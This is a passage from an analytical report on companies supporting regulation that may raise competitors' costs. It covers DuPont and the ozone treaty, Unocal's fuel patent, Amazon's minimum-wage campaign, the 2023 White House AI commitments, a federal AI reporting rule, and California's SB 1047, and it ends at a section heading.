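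The controls soon went further than DuPont had first wanted. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The London revisions set 2000 as the end date for production. The United States later brought its own date forward to the end of 1995, after DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up.

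DuPont's commercial plan worked less well than it had hoped. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on the remaining CFCs, whose restricted supply would otherwise have earned DuPont more. It also limited the use of HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had expected to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. Electronics manufacturers had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards. They switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a replacement.

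People still disagree about why DuPont changed sides. DuPont told Congress in 2007 that it was "responding to the rapid advances in the science", and one of its executives had testified earlier that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Greenpeace argues in *Du Pont* that the industry's strategy had always been to control the market for replacements once regulation came. Puller quotes the head of the United Nations Environment Programme as saying that the difficulties in negotiating the treaty were all about "who was going to gain an edge over who".

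The dates don't fit either account neatly. DuPont fought the EPA's plan in 1980, when CFCs were already a poor business and a company that only wanted to sell expensive substitutes could have welcomed it. But the plan covered only the United States, and the aerosol ban had shown what happened when American rules did not apply to European producers. A company interested only in profit could reasonably oppose a national ban and support a worldwide one.

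New science better explains the timing of the 1986 decision, but not why DuPont asked for so little. The company's scientists recommended holding production steady when EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85 per cent cut. The testimony about that one week in 1988 also explains little, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years by then. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political will, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together, which seems the most convincing reading.

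Legal risk also affects how to count DuPont's added cost. Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. If they were right, DuPont's alternative to the treaty was a domestic ban that left its European competitors free to keep selling. Compared with such a ban, the treaty may have saved DuPont money, even before counting any harm to smaller producers.

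None of this has done much damage to the treaty's reputation. When governments signed it, scientists were still unsure what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but aircraft measurements soon tied it to chlorine. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's phase-out with contributing to the ozone layer's healing, which scientists documented 30 years later. The treaty's limits would have protected the ozone layer just as well if DuPont had cared only about profit.

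### Unocal and California's cleaner petrol

In 1988 the California legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, to reduce emissions from cars, partly by changing the composition of petrol. Unocal, which then owned refineries in the state, was doing its own research on how different blends affect exhaust fumes. In December 1990 it applied for a patent based on that research.

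The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law, later accused Unocal of misleading the regulator. Muris, in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, the opinion he wrote in 2004 as the FTC's chairman, sets out the alleged sequence of events:

- **11 June 1991:** CARB held a workshop on its proposed standard. The proposal had no limit on T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel has evaporated.
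- **20 June:** Unocal showed CARB's staff research on the importance of T50, which was also central to many of its patent claims. Its managers decided not to disclose the application.
- **1 July:** Unocal gave CARB its equations for predicting emissions and asked it to keep them confidential, because they might be a competitive advantage.
- **27 August:** After CARB had agreed to develop a more flexible rule based on such predictions, Unocal wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to the public.
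- **22 November:** CARB adopted limits on eight properties of petrol. Unocal's pending claims covered five of them, including T50.

Unocal amended its claims the following March to match the standard more closely. The patent office granted the patent in February 1994, but Unocal did not announce it until January 1995. By then, according to the FTC, other refiners had made substantial progress in rebuilding their plants to meet the standard, an effort that cost billions of dollars in all.

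Six large oil companies sued to invalidate the patent and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents for every gallon of infringing petrol, and an appeals court upheld the judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Backs Gas Patent; Price Could Rise* reports that the royalties for five months of 1996 came to $69 million, or about 1.2 billion gallons at that rate. Including costs and lawyers' fees, the refiners paid Unocal $91 million. The Supreme Court let the patent stand in 2001.

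Unocal's own expert estimated that refiners would pass about 90 per cent of the royalty on to drivers through higher prices and absorb the rest, a little over half a cent a gallon. The FTC put the potential cost to Californian consumers at more than $500 million a year.

Puller treats the royalty as a way of raising rivals' production costs, and it did raise them. But Unocal finished selling its West Coast refineries in March 1997. After that, it had no refineries there that could benefit from its former competitors' higher costs, and it profited from the royalty itself. The royalty was also separate from the cost of making cleaner petrol. A refiner that could produce the new fuel at no extra cost would still have owed Unocal 5.75 cents a gallon if its blend fell within the patent.

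The FTC filed its complaint in March 2003, alleging that Unocal had gained monopoly power by deceiving CARB and the other refiners. In November an administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed it. He ruled that the law protected Unocal's attempts to influence the regulator, even if its statements were misleading. He also held that the FTC could not hear the remaining allegations because they depended on patent law.

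### The Noerr-Pennington doctrine

Chappell was applying the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which a firm that asks the government to act is generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so, even if the action would harm its competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), one of the two Supreme Court cases that gave the doctrine its name, a group of railroads had campaigned for laws that would damage the trucking business and had passed off its own publicity as the views of independent citizens and groups. The Court considered the deception unethical but irrelevant to whether the railroads had broken antitrust law.

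The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, regulates business and not politics; that elected representatives need to hear what people want; and that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. *Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials and confirmed that it applies even if a firm's purpose is to weaken competition.

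A well-established exception covers shams, in which a firm uses a government process itself to harm competitors and does not care about the outcome. In 1972 the Court let a case proceed against trucking companies accused of opposing their competitors' licence applications regardless of merit, to deny those competitors a fair hearing. The exception does not cover a firm that really wants the law it asks for.

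False statements are a harder problem. The Supreme Court has tolerated them in political campaigns but has suggested that they can lose protection in settings that work more like a court. CARB's rulemaking fell somewhere between the two. In July 2004 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to reinstate the complaint against Unocal. The FTC said that false petitioning loses protection only in limited circumstances, such as when:

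- it takes place outside the political arena;
- the false statement is deliberate, and others can check it against the facts;
- the statement is central to the outcome;
- it is possible to prove and remedy the effect without undermining the integrity of the agency that the firm deceived.

On the facts alleged, the commissioners thought CARB's proceedings were outside the political arena. The law limited CARB's discretion, and the agency had to rely on companies for facts and expected them to tell the truth.

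Antitrust law gives critics of codification little help, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine lets a firm lobby for a law in order to hurt its competitors without violating the Sherman Act. That protection covers Amazon's campaign for a higher minimum wage, and it would also cover an AI developer that asked Congress to require safety testing. Unocal's position was weaker because the FTC accused it not only of seeking a rule that suited it but also of deceiving a regulator about a checkable fact.

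The Unocal trial ran from October 2004 to January 2005, but the case settled before Chappell could rule on the evidence. The oil company Chevron was buying Unocal for 18 billion dollars, and in June both companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop their pending lawsuits and give up the remaining patent rights to the public. The settlement orders became final in August. Puller's article, published the following year, mentions only the earlier dismissal. A lawsuit by consumers over the prices they had paid later settled for 48 million dollars, according to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei.

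Unocal admitted no violation, and the FTC never obtained a ruling that Unocal had deceived anyone. The August letter described the *data* as non-proprietary, and a company can publish its test data while keeping a patent on the fuel. But eight weeks earlier, Unocal had told CARB that its equations might be a competitive advantage. A regulator who read both letters could easily conclude that the company had given up that advantage. Unocal's silence about the patent is also hard to defend, because state law required CARB to choose cost-effective standards and a royalty would change the cost.

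The settlement left California's fuel standard as it was. Drivers kept the cleaner petrol and no longer had to pay for Unocal's patents.

### Amazon and the 15-dollar wage

Amazon's *New $15 minimum wage is effective beginning this November 1* (2018) announced a minimum of $15 an hour for all the company's American workers, including more than 250,000 employees and over 100,000 seasonal staff. The previous minimum was $11, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Amazon raises its minimum wage to $15* (2018). Amazon also promised to lobby for a higher federal minimum, which had been $7.25 since 2009, but did not say how high it should be.

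In January 2021 Amazon endorsed the Raise the Wage Act, a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. It promoted the increase on podcasts and in full-page newspaper advertisements. Vice's *Why Amazon Is Flooding the Country With $15 Minimum Wage Ads* noted that Amazon was one of the few major employers already paying that much. Unlike DuPont, Amazon asked for a rule that matched its own practice exactly.

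Amazon's competitors would have had to pay their workers more, some much more than others. Walmart raised its minimum wage to 12 dollars in 2021, according to *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt and Weil 2024). The table shows the extra pay for one worker who earns an employer's lowest wage and works 40 hours a week all year.

| Employer | Lowest hourly wage | Rise needed to reach $15 | Extra pay per worker per year |
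|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15.00 | none | none |
| Walmart, 2021 | $12.00 | $3.00 | $6,240 |
| Employer paying the federal minimum | $7.25 | $7.75 | $16,120 |

These are upper limits, since the bill phased in the increase, many wages would have risen by 2025 anyway, and many states had minimums above the federal one. But employers pay wages for every hour worked, so the Cournot result for unit costs fits this case better than it fits a law requiring safety reports.

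The Job Creators Network, which campaigns for small businesses, called Amazon's support for a 15-dollar minimum wage a "thinly veiled attempt to kill its small business competitors" in *New Ad* (2021). The accusation is about size, but a small shop already paying 15 dollars would have owed nothing more, while even a company as large as Walmart would have had to pay substantially more.

If other employers had already followed Amazon and raised pay to keep their workers, a federal minimum wage of 15 dollars would have added little to their costs. Early evidence suggested they had. In *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages*, Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues (2021) used millions of online job advertisements to study pay rises at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco. They reported that other employers had raised low wages in response, most commonly to the same figure as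 the large retailer.

The researchers later found that this result came from a flaw in their method. They had mistaken mean reversion, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to rise back towards normal, for a response to the retailers. Suppose a shop offers between 12 and 16 dollars for different jobs and happens to advertise only a 12-dollar job just before Amazon's announcement, then a 14-dollar job after it. The data appear to show a 2-dollar rise, although the shop has not changed what it pays anyone. The effect on other employers disappeared when the researchers allowed for this with placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with false announcement dates.

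Derenoncourt and Weil then started again with payroll records covering about 18 million hourly workers. They studied 20 voluntary minimum wages at five of the largest American retailers, unnamed in the data. For each local area, they calculated how much a retailer's average wage would have to rise to bring all its workers up to the new minimum. For the 15-dollar policies, the required rise averaged 11 per cent, and the retailers' wages rose by 10.45 per cent. The method could therefore detect a pay rise that had certainly happened.

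It found no effect on wages at other employers in the following six months, even at those that had often hired from the retailers. The retailers' workers stayed longer, so the retailers needed fewer replacements, and other employers filled their own openings with different people. The journal version, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (2025), adds records from a major payroll provider and reports small, often negligible effects on other employers.

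The correction strengthens the critics' case. The original finding implied that competition was already raising other employers' pay to 15 dollars, so a law would have changed less. The new finding means that most of the gap between Amazon and lower-paying employers remained for a law to close. However, Derenoncourt and Weil warn against concluding that voluntary minimums had no influence nationally. The study measured only the effects of local competition, and many companies announced minimums in 2021 and 2022, when workers were scarce.

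The result also bears on Amodei's claim that AI companies copy one another's responsible practices when recruits ask for them. Shops and warehouses had a similar reason to match Amazon and mostly didn't, but they had a large pool of other workers to hire from. Derenoncourt and Weil contrast this with an earlier study of nurses, in which a 10 per cent pay rise at one group of hospitals raised pay at neighbouring ones by about 2 per cent. AI researchers are probably more like nurses, because few people can do the work.

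In February 2021 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, projected that the proposed 15-dollar minimum wage would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers, or 0.9 per cent, and the number of people in poverty by 900,000. According to Fortune (2021), the CBO thought that 17 million workers would otherwise earn less than 15 dollars an hour, so the law would still have affected many workers. Another 10 million who earned slightly more might also have received a rise. Affected workers would have gained a total of 333 billion dollars in pay between 2021 and 2031, while the federal deficit would have grown by 54 billion.

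On these figures, the law would have eliminated about one job for every twelve workers who earned less than the new minimum. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports higher minimum wages, called the benefits "enormous". Some economists also disputed the CBO's estimate of job losses, according to an article posted by the Senate office of Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the bill. People who accept all the numbers can still disagree about the law, since they may weigh one person's lost job against another's higher pay differently.

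Congress did not pass the bill, and the federal minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour when Derenoncourt and Weil published their paper in 2024, so Amazon's campaign never imposed this cost on anyone.

It is also not clear that Amazon wanted to. The Lever reported that Amazon's minimum-wage advertisements filled the front page of the *Washington Post*'s website hours after the newspaper had reported an antitrust suit against the company. That suggests a third motive, improving Amazon's reputation, which would not require the bill to pass. Amazon would also probably have lost some of its advantage in keeping workers if every employer had to pay 15 dollars an hour, much as Firm A loses its safety premium in the earlier example. In Derenoncourt and Weil's study, voluntary minimum wages reduced the rate at which workers left for other companies by up to 13 per cent.

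### Separating the private gain from the rule

In DuPont's case, the harm to the ozone layer was real, and Congress could tax part of the company's windfall without weakening the layer's protection. Unocal's gain came from an alleged deception, and the FTC could stop further royalties without changing the fuel standard.

Amazon's potential gain was much harder to separate from the law's purpose. Its competitors' costs would have risen mostly because they had to pay their workers more, which was what the law was meant to achieve. Exempting those competitors would have left their workers on lower wages. Whatever Amazon hoped to gain, the law's value therefore depended on a contested trade-off between pay and jobs. A law requiring AI developers to test their models is similar, because the added cost to developers that test less is largely the cost of the tests that are supposed to protect the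 public.

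## The 2023 White House commitments and the federal reporting rule that followed

It is much harder to check whether an AI developer tests its models or guards them against theft than to check that Amazon paid 15 dollars an hour, so the claim that a proposer already follows a practice often rests on the proposer's word. In July 2023 seven American companies publicly promised at the White House to follow such practices, and nine more did so within about a year. Researchers later compared the promises with the companies' own publications and found evidence for only about half of them. Meanwhile, the federal government tried to make some reporting compulsory, but a new president cancelled the effort before its main rule was final.

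### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. In the text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and flaws, with both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
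3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on what each new model can and can't do, including the results of safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
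8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The promises were narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could release a new model without having promised to test it or report on it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applied to a trailing company's next model.

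From the start, the plan included turning the commitments into law. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. In September it called them a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials had also consulted the companies when working out the terms, which gave the companies a chance to keep the likely starting point for a law close to what they already did.

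### What observers thought was already standard

Many observers thought the companies had promised little new. A New York Times report, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who said the commitments already reflected the companies' practices. It called the rules largely the "lowest common denominator" and noted that the companies would want to protect their model weights anyway, as intellectual property. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023), a newsletter article, described every commitment except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil.

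Others expected some changes. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, agreed that the companies already red-teamed their models but asked whether the commitments would force them to publish more than they would like. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that a White House official said some commitments would change the status quo for the companies.

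On the day the White House announced the commitments, political economist Victor Menaldo said established firms could "kind of game it to benefit them, and the newcomers don't have a say" (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023). But the commitments placed no duty on firms that hadn't signed, so they did not yet shift any cost to newcomers. His criticism makes more sense as a prediction about the law that might follow.

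Cohere, one of the smaller signatories, wanted regulation for a different reason. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios that guidelines on safeguards for medical or legal uses would make his customers more comfortable using AI. Such a rule could benefit Cohere by increasing demand for AI, even if it didn't raise any competitor's costs. The models of raising rivals' costs don't include this kind of gain.

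### Scoring the promises

The first reviews found patchy compliance. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that after a year most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

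Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out a much fuller study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the wording of the commitments left considerable room for interpretation.

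The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results, and either is the lowest for any of the eight commitments. The averages differ because Palantir's score is zero in the text but full marks in the detailed table. Ten other companies scored zero.

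A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, and describing how they guard their model weights could help a thief. In 2023 the New York Times singled out the weights as something companies would protect anyway, so the low score may be due to secrecy as much as neglect.

The scores for public reporting, which averaged 64 per cent, are easier to interpret because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for publishing safety evaluations. Even so, some companies may not have broken their promise, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model and the July wording did not cover models that were behind the leaders.

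Companies scored highest on watermarking, the commitment that had looked hardest, with an average of 92 per cent. That average was inflated because companies that don't generate audio or images automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do still averaged 84 per cent, and many of them followed a shared industry standard for labelling content.

Some scores are probably too generous. OpenAI and Microsoft received full marks for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although Stein-Perlman had found months earlier that both companies' schemes excluded important problems. The companies may have improved their schemes in between, but they could also get full credit under the rubric for even a modest constructive step.

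### What a law copying the promises would have cost the signatories

The overall scores include commitments that a safety law would be unlikely to require, such as helping with society's greatest challenges, for which Anthropic scored zero. Testing, protecting weights and public reporting are closer to what governments have considered making compulsory. The table shows how many indicators in those three areas Wang and colleagues found evidence for.

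| | Red-teaming (out of 3) | Weight security (out of 3) | Public reporting (out of 7) | Total (out of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If every missing point is a real gap in practice, a law that copied the promises would have cost Anthropic little, much as the critics say. It would have cost more for Microsoft and Amazon, which had five gaps each, and for Meta, which had six, although all three had made the same promises as Anthropic on the same day. A company's signature is therefore not proof that the law would cost it nothing, because the cost depends on the company's actual practices.

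The number of gaps is only a rough guide to cost. Two of OpenAI's three gaps were for lacking statements about its model's limitations and appropriate uses, which would cost little to write. Meta's gaps included all three indicators for weight security, but the commitment covered only unreleased weights, and Meta let people download some of its most advanced models. A law that copied this wording would have required Meta to guard a model's weights only until it released them.

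Some of the gaps are also at companies for which the promise made little sense. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. A law that applied only to frontier developers would have cost these companies nothing, however low they scored.

Even complete information about current practice wouldn't show what each company would have done without the law. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they had changed their behaviour. The 2023 commitments did not require this.

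### From promises to a reporting duty

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report to the government. The department set out the details in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Developers would have to report on:

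- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protect that process from attack;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they have done to make the model safer.

The rule's list of dangers overlapped heavily with the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Both included biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication. The rule's list omitted bias and discrimination, which the companies had also promised to test for.

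The department sent a first compulsory survey to companies in January 2024. The rule it proposed that September would have made the reporting regular:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify the department if it planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would do the same if it planned to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second.
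2. The department would send it detailed questions.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 more to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything unclear.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and described them all as well resourced, so the complaint that regulation overburdens small firms had little force against this rule.

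The argument about existing practice doesn't fit the rule well either. The rule would have made companies report the results of tests they had run, but it didn't require them to run any. A developer that had done no red-teaming could have reported just that, while one with a large testing programme would have had much more to write up, so the paperwork could have cost the more careful company more. The company that hadn't tested would have had to tell the government, but customers and recruits wouldn't have found out, because the law kept the answers confidential.

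The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place. A duty based on an executive order had done little to stop the signatories from relaxing their safety practices. The next president could cancel it, and even while it lasted, a company could have cut back its testing as long as it reported the results.

### The dispute over hours

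The Commerce Department estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered, but gave no figure per company. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, divided the total by 15, the department's highest estimate of the number of companies covered, and got 333 hours each (Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). If the rule covered only five companies, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

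Rinehart thought the official figure was probably too low. He cited trade groups that had told the department the same thing, and a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found serious faults in how agencies estimate paperwork. But the auditors' examples don't all support him. One agency had underestimated costs by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours.

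To get alternative figures, Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule and asked each how many hours compliance would take in the first year.

| Source | Hours per company, first year |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 |
| Official total divided by 15 | 333 |
| Grok | 380 |
| Claude | 1,140 |

For this rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one, Grok's was only 14 per cent above it, and only Claude's was much higher. Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources is therefore wrong here. It fits better with California's privacy rules, which he also examined. Claude and Grok estimated that a risk assessment under those rules would take 400 to 580 hours, while the state had estimated 120.

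Three models' estimates for the same question differed fourfold, which mostly shows how uncertain those estimates were. Rinehart had no record of the hours companies actually worked, so he couldn't tell which estimate was closest. He concedes that all such estimates are "heroic" and offers the models' figures as a rough check.

The highest estimate came from Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company and told a trade publication that the rule could cost each company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At the wage Rinehart quotes for lawyers, about $101 an hour, even the lower figure would pay for more than 5,600 hours of work at one company, which is more than the department expected the whole industry to spend on the rule.

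All of these amounts are small for a company that can afford such a training run. At the same wage, the official estimate comes to about $34,000 a year and Claude's to about $115,000. Wan's highest figure is about a quarter of the $3 million in legal overhead in the invented example of Firms A and B. These are fixed costs too, but they are far too small to drive such a company out of the market. If the proposed rule had been the only AI regulation, neither the proposer nor the laggard would have had much to gain or lose.

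### Duties to test, secure and withhold

The hours cover only reporting, not the work a company reports on, which is where the serious costs arise once a law requires it. A duty to red-team would mean hiring specialists and paying for computing time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, nine of the 16 signatories received no credit for internal red-teaming. Any of the nine that developed its own models and actually did no testing would have to build a programme from nothing, while Anthropic and OpenAI would mainly continue their existing work. The critics' argument is strongest for this kind of duty.

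A duty to secure model weights could be expensive for the proposers too. Apart from the disputed result for Palantir, no company showed evidence of all three protections that the study looked for. These protections are fairly basic, and a law written to stop a foreign intelligence service would presumably require much more of everyone.

The 2023 commitments did not require companies to withhold a model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text didn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should publish a model's weights. A company could test a model, find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without violating the wording of its commitments. A law that copied the commitments word for word would have allowed the same.

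Withholding a model can cost a developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in 2 billion dollars a year, and a law delays its release by 30 days. The developer loses up to 164 million dollars in sales, more than 1,400 times the cost of Claude's 1,140 hours. Some customers would wait, so the real loss would be lower. The company with the most valuable model ready to release would lose the most, and it could easily be the company that asked for the law.

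## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish how they manage such risks and to follow what they publish.

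State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" that put the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). A year later, his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described SB 53 in almost the same words. The description fits SB 53 far better, because SB 1047 would have imposed new costs on even the most careful companies, while SB 53 adds so little to anyone's costs that there isn't much to shift onto others.

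### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. Before it started training one, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers;
- be able to shut down the training, the model and every derivative of it under the developer's control;
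- adopt a written safety and security protocol, with tests for "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least 500 million dollars of damage.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess its model before release and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have required annual independent audits from 2026, and given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill defined incidents broadly enough to include the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

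Only the protocol was clearly existing practice. In a letter to the legislature that July, Anthropic (2024) compared the protocol to the safety frameworks that Anthropic and several other developers had already adopted. Sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit two months earlier. But a company that writes a voluntary framework decides for itself how much safety is enough, whereas under SB 1047 the state could have sued a company whose protocol fell short of reasonable care.

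A first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later one up to 30 per cent. Those limits come to 10 million and 30 million dollars for a model at the threshold, and 100 million and 300 million for a model that took a billion dollars of computing.

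One clause could have let a careful company raise its rivals' costs without further lobbying. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have asked whether its protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparable models. Each time a leading developer improved its protocol, the others would have faced more legal risk if they didn't do the same. Puller's model of pollution rules has a similar mechanism, but it requires a regulator to tighten the standard, which this clause would have done automatically.

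### What the companies said about SB 1047

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024. The company argued in a letter that AI safety was too young a field for the state to dictate methods, and cited its own experience. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed that the state require each company to publish a safety plan but leave the contents to the company. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that had no plan, didn't follow the one they had, or lied about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also wanted to remove from the bill a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, rules on uniform pricing,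 and a duty on cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing.

A critic could fairly say that most of these requests matched Anthropic's own practice. They asked to keep the published plan, which the company already had, and to remove much of what it didn't do. The exception is liability, which could have cost Anthropic a great deal, although a company that trusted its own plan would expect to be liable less often than its competitors.

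The legislature accepted some of the changes, but Anthropic's complaints about the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the breadth of the whistleblower rules had no effect. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. It expected the burden to be feasible "for companies like ours", and added that some companies had still not adopted safety plans and others had been vague about theirs. Anthropic thus came close to admitting that the cost would fall unevenly, although it presented these gaps in other companies' practices as a reason to pass the bill.

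OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the same day. In its letter, it said little about the cost of particular duties and argued mainly that safety rules with national security implications belong at the federal level. It also praised the federal commitments for having "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to standardise safety work across the industry. So OpenAI did not oppose codification as such. A federal law with the same duties would have bound all the American competitors that SB 1047 covered, as well as others.

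Meta had a better reason to object, because it let people download its most advanced models. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Meta also feared developers would be responsible for whatever others did with their models. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

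The shutdown duty, which opponents often called a "kill switch", applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on a stranger's computer. Meta would have faced a harder problem earlier, because a developer had to take reasonable care that critical harm would not come from modified versions of its model, which could include versions other people had fine-tuned. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta could not monitor how people used its model or withdraw access once they had downloaded the weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports the worry that the liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing open-weight models, which many start-ups use because they can't afford to train their own.

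Here SB 1047 could have shifted costs between large companies, but because of a difference in business model. Meta could have faced this shift even with the best testing programme in the industry. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open-source software and AI, raised similar concerns while supporting the aim of responsible development. A trade coalition's veto request (Computer & Communications Industry Association [CCIA], 2024) compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

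Wiener responded that companies with good practices might not keep them, and he wanted to remove their option to relax those practices. He told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they will face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that companies even followed their current procedures. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand people in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval. If he was right, a law enforcing OpenAI's own procedures would have cost the company more than its published policies suggested.

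### From the veto to a narrower bill

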